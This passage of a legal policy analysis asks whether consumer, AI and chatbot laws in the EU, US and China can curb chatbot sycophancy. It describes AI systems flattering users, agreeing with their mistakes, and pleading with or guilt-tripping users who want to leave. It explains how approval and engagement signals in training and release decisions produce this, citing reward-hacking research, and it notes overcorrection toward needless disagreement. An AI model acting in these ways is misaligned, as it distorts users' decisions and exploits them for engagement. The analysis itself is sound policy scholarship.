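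Flattery is hard to place on either side of this line. When a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant, it fails the Commission's description of good persuasion because it gives the user a poor basis for judging the plan. But the praise may only confirm what she already believed. A company could say that its chatbot supports her choice rather than trying to change it, as a manipulator would. That defence is weaker if she was undecided, or if she would have dropped the plan after an honest answer. The ban concerns the decision she would have made without the flattery, which may differ from the one she was leaning toward when she asked.

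Significant harm is a much harder test for flattery. Losing one's life savings or dying by suicide would clearly meet it, unlike reluctance to apologise after a quarrel, but nobody has shown that flattery causes such severe outcomes. Small losses across many users are harder to build a case on under the Act than under US law. In the invented case, each person who follows the bad advice loses $200, which is unlikely to be significant for most of them. The Act mentions harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, so an authority could try to add the losses together, but that approach is untested.

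Article 5(1)(b) has the same threshold but protects a narrower group of people. It could apply if a companion app for teenagers praised their plans to starve themselves. It less clearly covers lonely people, because loneliness is not obviously a "specific social or economic situation". The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little about flattery.

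The bans have not become noticeably better suited to chatbots since 2025. Roeingh wrote in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (October 2026) that the Act was not designed with people's relationships with conversational AI in mind. Legislators wrote Article 5 for the worst cases, and it is a serious threat to a company in those cases, but it is not a rule about everyday flattery.

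### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 national versions of the old directive. It would keep the directive's general clause and rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and add a chapter on digital fairness. A company that breached any duty in that chapter would automatically be acting unfairly, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

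The proposed Digital Fairness Act covers shops as well as websites, so Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would have been a more accurate name. They also point to Article 3(3), under which continuing to use a service would be a transactional decision. This would turn the Commission's 2021 guidance into binding law. It may be the most useful change for a case about flattery, because an authority could rely on evidence that people returned to a chatbot or stayed longer, without having to find customers who paid for another month.

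A regulator would still need to show that the company impaired users' ability to decide. A design that lengthens conversations because people find them useful would remain lawful, and one that lengthens them because people find them pleasant probably would too.

Article 5(3) would also change the definition of a vulnerable consumer. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it would recognise any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A recent bereavement or a mental-health crisis might qualify, even if the person belongs to no obviously vulnerable group. This is relevant to chatbots because people often tell them about such things. Whether a company must act on what users disclose in private conversations is a separate question that raises privacy problems.

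Article 10 would ban interfaces designed, organised or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that it would cover every trader with an online interface. Chatbot companies could therefore not avoid the rule by arguing that they are not platforms. The overlap with consumer law would no longer matter either, because Article 10 would itself be consumer law.

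Article 10 could therefore apply quite directly to the hidden update. The company designed and operated the chatbot, knew that it had become worse at correcting people, and let them keep relying on it. A harder case is a chatbot that has always flattered people and whose maker has never promised that it wouldn't. An authority would have to call the flattery manipulative, and the company would argue that manipulation in a consumer law still means distorting an economic choice. The article's wording supports the company, since it also bans interfaces that "otherwise materially distort" economic behaviour, which suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting it.

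A blacklist accompanies the general ban. *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, points out that EU law has had no official definition of dark patterns beyond online platforms, so a list would make the law more predictable. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that the draft leaked two days before publication named ten designs. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists all ten, including making it harder to cancel than to sign up, pre-selecting extra items and using confusing double negatives. A regulator would not have to prove harm in each case for a listed design.

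None of the ten designs is flattery, but three could affect companion apps. The first is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and the second is constantly pressing people to change a choice they have already made. A chatbot that keeps begging a user to stay after she has said goodbye might breach either ban. The third is a notification that falsely suggests someone has contacted the user, which an app might send in a character's name. The Commission could later add a kind of flattery to the blacklist without a new law, but like the FTC, it would first need to define it precisely.

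The proposal would also raise the possible fines. The Commission itself could investigate the largest cross-border cases and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep their present powers in coordinated cross-border cases, where the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The invented company earns $2.4 billion a year from subscriptions, a quarter of it in the EU, so the Commission could fine it up to $144 million. A maximum fine of 4% of its EU revenue would be $24 million. In the US, the FTC could not fine it under section 5 for a first offence.

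None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force. Germany had already objected in October to turning the directive into a regulation, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). A year before the proposal appeared, Goodwin thought the law might enter into force by late 2027. Even on that timetable, companies would not have to comply until late 2028.

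### Is flattery an addictive design?

The proposal also has rules on addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text this autumn, in this proposal and in the KIDS Act, a separate Commission proposal on children's safety online.

Addictive features are those that can lead to excessive or compulsive use. Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, daily streaks and misleading push notifications as examples. Companies could still offer these features to adults but would have to let adults turn them off. The Commission could add other features later.

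Press reports of the leaked draft suggested that the rules would go further for chatbots. According to Eastmoney, users would also have the right to switch off AI features that simulate a personal relationship to encourage them to keep interacting. Punto Informatico also mentioned specific provisions for such chatbots. Ströbele Romero does not mention them in her account of the published proposal. She lists only examples, so the published text may still include the provision, but this is unconfirmed.

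Even if it did survive, it would cover only part of the problem. A companion chatbot that says it missed the user is simulating a relationship, but a tax chatbot that agrees with a customer's wrong calculation is not, although its flattery could cost her more. A company could therefore switch off the friendly persona and still let the chatbot agree with users' mistakes.

The case for treating flattery itself as addictive is currently weak. The small effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial are some evidence of growing reliance, but not of compulsion. The case is stronger for chatbot farewells that appeal to guilt or curiosity, because people kept writing after they had said they wanted to leave.

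The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive design as "made-up" in a statement by its head of European tech policy (ITIF, 2026). It argues that the Commission could not cite any clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It also points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and argues that a law against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could just as well apply to books and television.

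ITIF is right that "addictive" suggests a medical finding that nobody has made, and this applies even more to flattery than to endless scrolling. But legislators do not need a diagnosis to regulate a product that makes people spend more time on it than they want to, just as the law on cancelling subscriptions does not require proof that anyone is ill. The comparison with books is more useful as a warning about vague wording. "Excessive" needs a baseline, and hours of use are a poor one because a person may happily spend all evening with a novel or a chatbot. People's stated wish to stop would be a better one. By that baseline, a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is a clear case, but ordinary flattery mostly is not.

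The Commission also counts consumers' lost time in the €13.7 billion of harm a year that it expects the proposal to prevent, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Eastmoney puts economic losses alone at €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, and companies' continuing costs at €678 million a year. If the two harm figures are comparable, lost time makes up more than a third of the expected benefit. A regulator that accepts this approach could count unwanted hours with a chatbot as harm even when nobody has lost money. But it would have to separate the unwanted hours from the rest, which is difficult when people are enjoying themselves.

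Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, welcomes much of it but argues that it leaves users to protect themselves. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants companies to switch addictive features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears that the switches will become a new "stupid cookie banner" that people click away. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replies that many adults like such features, such as streaks that keep them learning a language, and that the switches would have to be very visible.

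EDRi's objection is stronger for flattery than for streaks. Someone learning Spanish can see the streak and decide whether it helps her, but people often take flattering advice for impartial, so they have no reason to look for a switch that turns the flattery off. Many people also prefer a flattering chatbot, so they would probably leave the flattery on anyway.

Making plain advice the default would protect people who never open the settings. This is at least partly feasible, since changing a model's instructions can make it agree less. But a company can't switch flattery off completely, as it can with autoplay, because flattery isn't a separate feature. A regulator would have to decide how much agreement is acceptable by default, which is more a standard for the quality of advice than a rule about addiction.

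The table gives the likely result under each law for an adult user.

| Law | Main test | Who is covered | Verdict on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading, aggressive or careless conduct likely to change a transactional decision | Any trader dealing with EU consumers | Probably covers a hidden drop in accuracy; probably not praise alone |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Interface that deceives, manipulates or impairs free decisions | Online platforms, except for practices under consumer or data law | Mostly out of reach for standalone chatbots |
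| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive technique, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | Only in severe cases, with cause hard to prove |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | As above, where the victim is vulnerable by age, disability or situation | Only in severe cases; loneliness alone is doubtful |
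| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposal) | Interface likely to deceive, manipulate or distort economic behaviour | Any trader with an online interface | Better prospects, since continued use would count; enjoyment alone is not enough |
| Digital Fairness Act, addictive design (proposal) | Feature that can lead to excessive or compulsive use | Consumer services with such features | Weak for ordinary flattery, stronger for pleas not to leave |

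## What do rules written for chatbots require, and would they curb flattery?

Rules written for chatbots avoid some of the problems of applying general consumer law to flattery. A regulator may not have to decide whether a chatbot's reply counts as an interface, or identify a purchase that the reply distorted. But the earliest of these laws deal mainly with suicide and with chatbots that pass for human. Later ones address emotional dependence, which only partly overlaps with flattery. California's second chatbot law, signed in September 2026, names flattery, but it protects only children, and its wording fits praise better than agreement with the user.

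### Notices and suicide protocols

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that offer Californians a companion chatbot. It defines this as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt. A product doesn't have to be sold as a companion, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, as Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*. Including them seems sensible. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for company is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and design features.

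As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) imposes modest duties on chatbot companies, and none of its provisions concern praise, agreement or engagement. A company must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

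A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 listed sycophancy first among concerns about companion chatbots. An earlier version of SB 243, summarised in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement. That provision would have suited a chatbot that gives affection unpredictably better than one that simply flatters, because praise in nearly every reply is predictable. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) still gave the bill's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the enacted law left out the reward provision.

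New York had already passed a companion law with similar transparency and safety provisions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The law, which took effect in November 2025, doesn't mention flattery either. It requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterward that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

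### California's ban on excessive praise

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he asked for an approach that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The replacement for AB 1064, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, passed its final Senate vote 39–0.

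From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent it from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

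"Disproportionate to the context" is a reasonable standard. It resembles Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excessive praise, and it allows a chatbot to praise a small child more generously than a teenager. But the statute sets no numerical threshold. The maker of a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did comparatively well in those researchers' tests, could argue that some overpraise is unavoidable. A prosecutor could answer that the same model almost never overpraised on chemistry. The company would reply that much of what teenagers ask about can't be checked against a correct answer the way chemistry can.

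The larger gap is that "flattery" may not include agreement. In ordinary English, flattery means insincere praise, and a court would probably read the statute that way. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she is going to drop a friend who forgot her birthday. The reply "What a strong, self-aware decision" is flattery in the ordinary sense. The reply "Yes, you'd be right to" may not be, although it could do more to end the friendship. Other items on the list cover agreement with the most dangerous plans, such as self-harm, disordered eating or seriously hurting someone else, but not everyday validation.

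Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that exposed 20,000 children to excessive praise could owe up to $100 million if a court found the violation negligent, or $300 million if it was intentional. Families can sue only for actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Private plaintiffs also cannot use a breach of Adam's Law to sue under the state's general ban on unlawful business practices.

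The law also defines a dark pattern as "a design choice" that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decisions or choice. California's privacy law refers instead to a user interface, which leaves it unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts. The new wording would largely remove that doubt, but the law bans dark patterns only in the interfaces for the safety features and controls it requires. For example, a company may not hide the parental settings. Only the clause on praise and flattery directly covers training a chatbot to please people.

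Adults could benefit indirectly. A company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. The second option also limits each user to one hour per session and two hours per day, unless the company actually knows that the user is an adult, so most companies will surely prefer to check ages. They could then give children's accounts stricter instructions and leave the adult product alone, since instructions can change how much a model gives in. If a company retrained the underlying model instead, adults would get the less flattering version too.

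Adam's Law may also leave a gap in protection for minors. It repeals SB 243's break reminders when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own safeguards do not apply until six months later.

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill's duties as overly prescriptive, according to a California Assembly analysis, and a start-up group objected to the cost. The Children's Advocacy Institute complained that a parallel bill did not go far enough, according to another Assembly analysis. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026, which requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, a broader category than companion chatbots as California defines them.

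### Rules against emotional dependence

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in April, the law firm Latham & Watkins reports. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in China, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Unlike California's main protections, they are not limited to children. They probably wouldn't cover a tax assistant that offers no such interaction, even if it agreed with its users' mistakes.

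Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says the measures aim to curb emotional dependency. Companies must detect distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control of their data. None of these duties is about praise or agreement, though a company trying to limit dependence might have reason to reduce both. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), think the measures define their central concepts poorly and identify vulnerable people by too few criteria. They propose considering a user's mental state and requiring risk testing in advance. Both changes would help with flattery, which may be harmless to most users but dangerous to someone losing touch with reality.

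Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, contrasts an earlier draft of China's rules with the first laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws treat the chatbot as a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach builds social values into the design. This was a fair description of SB 243, but it fits California's newer Adam's Law much less well, because that law regulates how warmly a chatbot may speak to a child.

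In the EU, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, to protect minors from what European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* calls "risky digital services and AI systems". Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are very small, monitor them afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except where safety required it. The duties would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

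Flattery is at most implied. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh observes that consistently empathic and agreeable replies can make a bot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one. On that reading, Article 14 could cover a chatbot that always takes the child's side, but it would be much harder to apply to a homework helper that accepts wrong answers in a neutral tone. A separate article on compulsive use applies only to social media and video platforms.

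Members of Congress have proposed similar national rules. The Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. A House bill described by Whitford (2026) would make developers disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence.

| Rule | Status | Main beneficiaries | Maximum penalty | Is flattery named? |
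|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extras for known minors | Private suits: $1,000 per violation or actual losses, if greater | No |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users | $15,000 a day | No |
| Adam's Law, California | Most duties from July 2027 | Children | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Yes |
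| China's measures | In force since July 2026 | All users | Mainly through the laws they implement, such as the Cybersecurity Law | Not among the duties Xinhua lists |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Minors | 6% of worldwide revenue for very large platforms | Implied at most |

The European figure comes from *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, where LaCasse describes it as applying to very large platforms. Standalone chatbots would come under the AI Act's supervisory system, so they may face a different maximum.

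### What the rules would change

These laws use a fairly small set of tools, and legislators could add others. Most of them leave at least one important source of flattery unaddressed.

| Kind of rule | Source of flattery it reaches | How a company could comply and keep flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to a machine | None | Show the notice |
| Break reminders and time limits | None, though exposure falls | Flatter within the permitted time |
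| Memory off by default | Stored profiles of the user | Keep similar information as "preferences" |
| Ban on designing for dependence | Human-like persona, perhaps memory | Drop the persona and go on agreeing |
| Limit on approval or retention as training signals | Preference training | Use retention to choose which version to release |
| Testing before release | Whatever the tests measure | Test for something else |
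| Outside audit | Failure to follow the company's own policy | Adopt an undemanding policy |
| User control over tone | Instructions given to the model | Make the flattering setting the default |

The most common rule, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, is the least useful here, since knowing that the adviser was a machine did not protect people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann think people make allowances for a chatbot's slant when they expect it, so a notice such as "this chatbot tends to take your side" might work better, though users might stop noticing it after several conversations.

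Break reminders come too late to prevent most of the harm researchers have measured. Cheng and colleagues' participants changed their view of a quarrel after eight turns, while SB 243 allows three hours before the first reminder. Time limits are easier to justify for the rare conversations that run to thousands of messages and end in delusion. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law would interrupt those conversations, but only for children, and nobody has shown that making a deluded user stop for the night keeps them from resuming the next day.

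**Memory limits look more promising**, though legislators adopted them mainly for other reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles had the largest effect on flattery of anything they measured. Adam's Law turns off persistent memory for children unless a parent changes the setting, and the KIDS Act would do something similar. The benefit would depend heavily on the model, and the study did not involve children.

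Companies can get around a memory limit. Adam's Law doesn't count information that enables "user preferences" as persistent memory, and a saved preference such as "I'm a sensitive person who needs support" could have much the same effect as a profile. Forgetting also has a drawback. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a chatbot that has no record of it. The KIDS Act's safety exception is meant for such cases, but a company can use it only by keeping some record of what the child said.

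A ban on designing for dependence would cover the relationship-seeking behaviour that Kirk and colleagues tested, and their results suggest that people would become less attached to chatbots that did less of it. It is doubtful that the ban would also improve people's judgement, because flattering advice can distort judgement even when its tone isn't warm.

Companies would also have trouble predicting which designs create dependence. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, flattery had only a small effect on how much people relied on the chatbot for advice, even after three weeks. It is hard to say whether a regulator should call that an emotional dependency. A company that ran a one-week test with a few hundred people would probably find no effect, and could honestly report that it had found no risk.

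Of the rules in the table, a limit on training signals is aimed most directly at how flattery develops. SB 243 and Adam's Law contain none, and Roeingh notes that Article 14 of the KIDS Act does not expressly address model training. A complete ban on approval signals would be a mistake, since users also click thumbs-down on answers that are confusing or wrong. A cap on their weight is more attractive, but no single number would work. In a weighted sum of quality and approval, the accurate answer wins only if the weight on approval is below

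quality gap ÷ (quality gap + approval gap).

The invented scores used earlier to explain training had gaps of 0.2 and 0.4, which gives the limit of one third. If the quality gap is only 0.05 because the mistake is subtle, the limit drops to about 0.11. A legal cap of one third would therefore protect users from glaring flattery but not from the kind they are least likely to notice.

Companies could also select for engagement when they choose which version of a chatbot to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions without any engagement signal, tests each on a small share of users and releases the one that brings the most people back. If flattery brings people back, that version will tend to be one of the more flattering ones. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar effect on some prompts when they picked the top-scoring answer from many, without retraining the chatbot. A useful limit would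 have to cover release decisions as well as training.

### Tests, audits and settings

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update, but not for flattery. That omission supports making tests compulsory, but the main weakness of compulsory testing is that it could leave out flattery too. Adam's Law would require OpenAI to evaluate the harms the statute defines, which are physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The law lists flattery separately, as behaviour to prevent, so a company could complete its risk assessment without measuring how often its chatbot overpraises users. Companies also choose their own test methods, though they must explain why if they rely only on public benchmarks. That requirement is useful because flattery benchmarks give different results for which models are worst.

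Even a weak assessment leaves a written record. Outsiders know about the doubts of OpenAI's testers only because the company chose to disclose them. Under Adam's Law, an auditor could ask for the documents.

The audits cover more than the risk assessments do. The auditor must describe the company's controls for every duty toward children, including the one on flattery, and the testing behind its safety measures. Companies already offering a chatbot have until January 2029 for their first audit, so the audits have no track record yet. The public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers many dedicated companion apps, including some that De Freitas and colleagues found sending pleas to stay to users who were leaving. The ban on discouraging breaks still applies to exempt companies.

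User controls would respect people's different tastes, but many adults would choose the flattering setting. For children, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favors parental controls over uniform restrictions because families want different things from technology. This argument works well for screen time and sexual content, where parents know roughly what a setting will do. But parents can't easily tell whether a chatbot agrees too much without reading the conversations, and they may be as pleased as their child when a chatbot tutor calls every essay excellent.

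### How agreeable should a chatbot be?

Any effective rule against flattery could cause overcorrection, because a company under pressure to reduce flattery can simply make its chatbot disagree more, including with people who are right.

Suppose users make 80 correct statements and 20 mistaken ones. A chatbot agrees with 90% of the correct statements and 20% of the mistaken ones, so it wrongly disputes eight and wrongly agrees with four. The company then subtracts one point from the reward for any answer that agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right. In the idealised model of training, with β = 1, this penalty divides the odds of agreement by about 2.7.

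| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes accepted | 4 | 1.7 |
| Correct statements disputed | 8 | 18.6 |
| Total errors | 12 | 20.3 |

Flattery has fallen by more than half, but the chatbot has become much worse. A regulator who looked only at the first row would conclude that it had improved. Better training would penalise agreement only where the user is wrong, but that requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is easy in arithmetic and often impossible in a quarrel between friends.

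Real models have shown milder versions of the problem, such as Claude Sonnet 5's "wet blanket" replies. A company should still address flattery, but it should measure discouragement at the same time.

Under Adam's Law, a company can pay up to $5,000 per child for negligently allowing too much praise, but that clause has no penalty for too little, so a cautious lawyer would recommend a chatbot that hardly praises children at all. A nervous pupil who has just solved a first equation would then miss out on encouragement. The clause on emotional support creates a similar incentive. It allows a chatbot to listen but prohibits it from encouraging reliance, and the simplest way to comply is to just give an unhappy teenager a phone number to call. A company can also escape most of the duties by excluding children altogether, which is close to the outcome Newsom said he wanted to avoid when he vetoed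 AB 1064.

The terms "reasonable measures" and "disproportionate to the context" give courts some room to prevent this. But a prosecutor, and eventually a judge, would have to decide, for example, how much encouragement is proportionate for a 12-year-old's poem. Experts disagree about the milder forms of flattery, so they would offer little help in borderline cases.

Regulators could avoid some of these judgements by requiring consistency instead of a particular degree of warmth. Suppose two sisters quarrel, and each describes the same facts to the same chatbot. A chatbot that tells each sister she is right would fail, and so would one that tells each she is wrong, because both change their verdict depending on who is asking. A chatbot that blames the older sister in both conversations would pass, whether it did so gently or bluntly. This standard would not catch excessive praise for a poem,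 which has no opposing side, and it would let through a chatbot that was consistently mistaken. But it would deal with agreement, which Adam's Law mostly misses, and leave companies free to decide how friendly their chatbots should be.

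## Must a regulator prove that the company meant it?

Most consumer laws let a regulator stop a practice without proving that the company intended it. The company's state of mind matters mainly when a court decides how much the company must pay. The EU's AI Act bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the European Commission reads that phrase so broadly that a company could break the ban by accident. Evidence of what a company knew can still raise the penalty and make other parts of the case easier to prove.

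### What each law requires

Neither the FTC's unfairness test nor its deception test mentions intent. A company can injure its customers by accident, and an advert can mislead people even if its writer believed it was true.

A company's knowledge matters when the FTC seeks money. If the FTC has a formal rule against a practice, it can seek penalties from a company that broke the rule knowing that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A court can also fairly infer that knowledge from the circumstances. Refunds depend on what a reasonable person would have known about the conduct, so executives could not avoid them just by proving that they never thought about it.

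Proof of intent can also make a case easier for the FTC to prove. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC infers that an implied claim matters to customers if the seller meant to make it. If an email showed that a chatbot company wanted its adverts to suggest impartial advice, the FTC would therefore not have to prove that customers cared about impartiality.

Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, has a lower bar for penalties. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. The statute counts a violation as wilful even if the company only "should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a careless company can face the same maximum penalty as one that acted deliberately.

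The company must have had reason to know that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Knowing that its chatbot flattered people is not enough. The company could argue that no court had ever found flattery to be unfair or deceptive. That argument is respectable if the company promised nothing, but poor if it advertised "honest advice" while its own tests showed the advice getting worse.

Florida has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state's law allows such suits against officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney. For that claim, what Altman knew would matter much more than what OpenAI's testers knew.

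EU consumer law is clearest about orders to stop a practice. Under Article 11 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can issue them without proof "of intention or negligence on the part of the trader". Intent was also one of the issues in the Hungarian cable case. The Court of Justice's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015) recounts that the consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints for giving a customer the wrong date, and that a Budapest court cancelled the fine because the company had not meant to mislead him. The Court of Justice held that a practice that meets the definition of misleading is unfair without any separate inquiry into professional diligence (passage reproduced in IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer*).

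Good intentions and real effort don't help either. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an Austrian tour operator that advertised exclusive access to certain hotels and had secured that exclusivity in its contracts with them. The operator argued that this was professional diligence, but its brochure was still wrong, and the Court of Justice did not accept diligence as a defence. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that promises honest advice cannot defend the promise by showing how carefully it trained the model. Care matters more if the company promised nothing and the authority has to rely on the directive's general clause. The directive leaves penalties to the member states, so the role of fault in setting fines can vary by country.

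### "Purposefully" in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act uses the word "purposefully", which suggests that intent is required. But it also refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, and "effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary. One way to reconcile the two is that the technique must be deliberate but the distortion can be accidental. A company that designed its chatbot to exploit lonely people's attachment would then be responsible for serious harm it never wanted, but a company that unintentionally trained its chatbot to flatter would not.

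The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* go further. Under them, a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to do so. The aim can even be the AI system's rather than that of anyone at the company. A regulator can therefore meet this part of the test by proving that the provider intended to distort behaviour, but does not have to. A footnote to the Commission's example of manipulation learned from human feedback cites the paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, so the drafters had evidently come across research on flattery, though they did not list flattery as a manipulative technique.

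The history of the Act supports part of this reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and legislators later added those that merely have that effect. But when they extended the ban beyond subliminal techniques to manipulative ones, they wrote "purposefully" before "manipulative", and they presumably intended the word to have some effect.

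*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that a regulator would have to prove intention but that the Act treats harm as intended if it was reasonably foreseeable. This argument relies on a 2023 draft of the Act, so it is weaker authority than the Commission's reading of the final text. The two readings may have much the same result for flattery, because any large chatbot company can now foresee that training on approval may produce it.

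The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice will have the final say. The guidelines also call for the bans to be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. A company could cite that passage against the Commission to argue that "purposefully" should have its ordinary meaning.

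| Law | State of mind for basic liability | Where state of mind affects the money |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | None | Penalties for breaking a rule need actual or fairly implied knowledge; refunds after an order need conduct a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Florida's consumer law | None | Penalties need a company that knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive |
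| Adam's Law, California (from July 2027) | Failure to take reasonable measures | Intent raises the maximum from $5,000 to $15,000 per child |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | None for misleading practices; lack of professional diligence under the general clause | National law decides |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Disputed; none on the Commission's reading, unless the behaviour was incidental and the company took precautions | Intent or negligence affects the size of the fine |

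### Why intent is hard to find

When a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant, nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentence, so an investigator can't ask its author why, as they could with a bank clerk who lied to a customer. Employees chose the training signals, the weights, the tests and the standing instructions, usually for other reasons. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers built many candidates for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe, and that their aims included better science, coding and intuition. A process like this can produce flattery even if nobody asked for it.

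Knowledge is also spread across a company's employees. The engineer who adds a thumbs-up signal may know that rewarding approval can favour answers that agree with the user. An analyst may see return visits rise, a tester may notice the gushing tone, and the executive who approves the launch may read only a summary. American courts have disagreed about whether to combine what individual employees know and treat the company as knowing all of it.

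A company can also intend a result without knowing what produces it. If it releases whichever version brings the most people back, and they come back because that version flatters them, it has selected for flattery without deciding to. It would be unfair to call this deliberate flattery, but it isn't quite an accident, because the company chose to select for whatever brings people back, whether or not it is good for them. Florida's "should have known" test suits this situation better than a test of intent, because it lets the state ask whether a sensible company would have checked why people were returning.

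### The by-product defence

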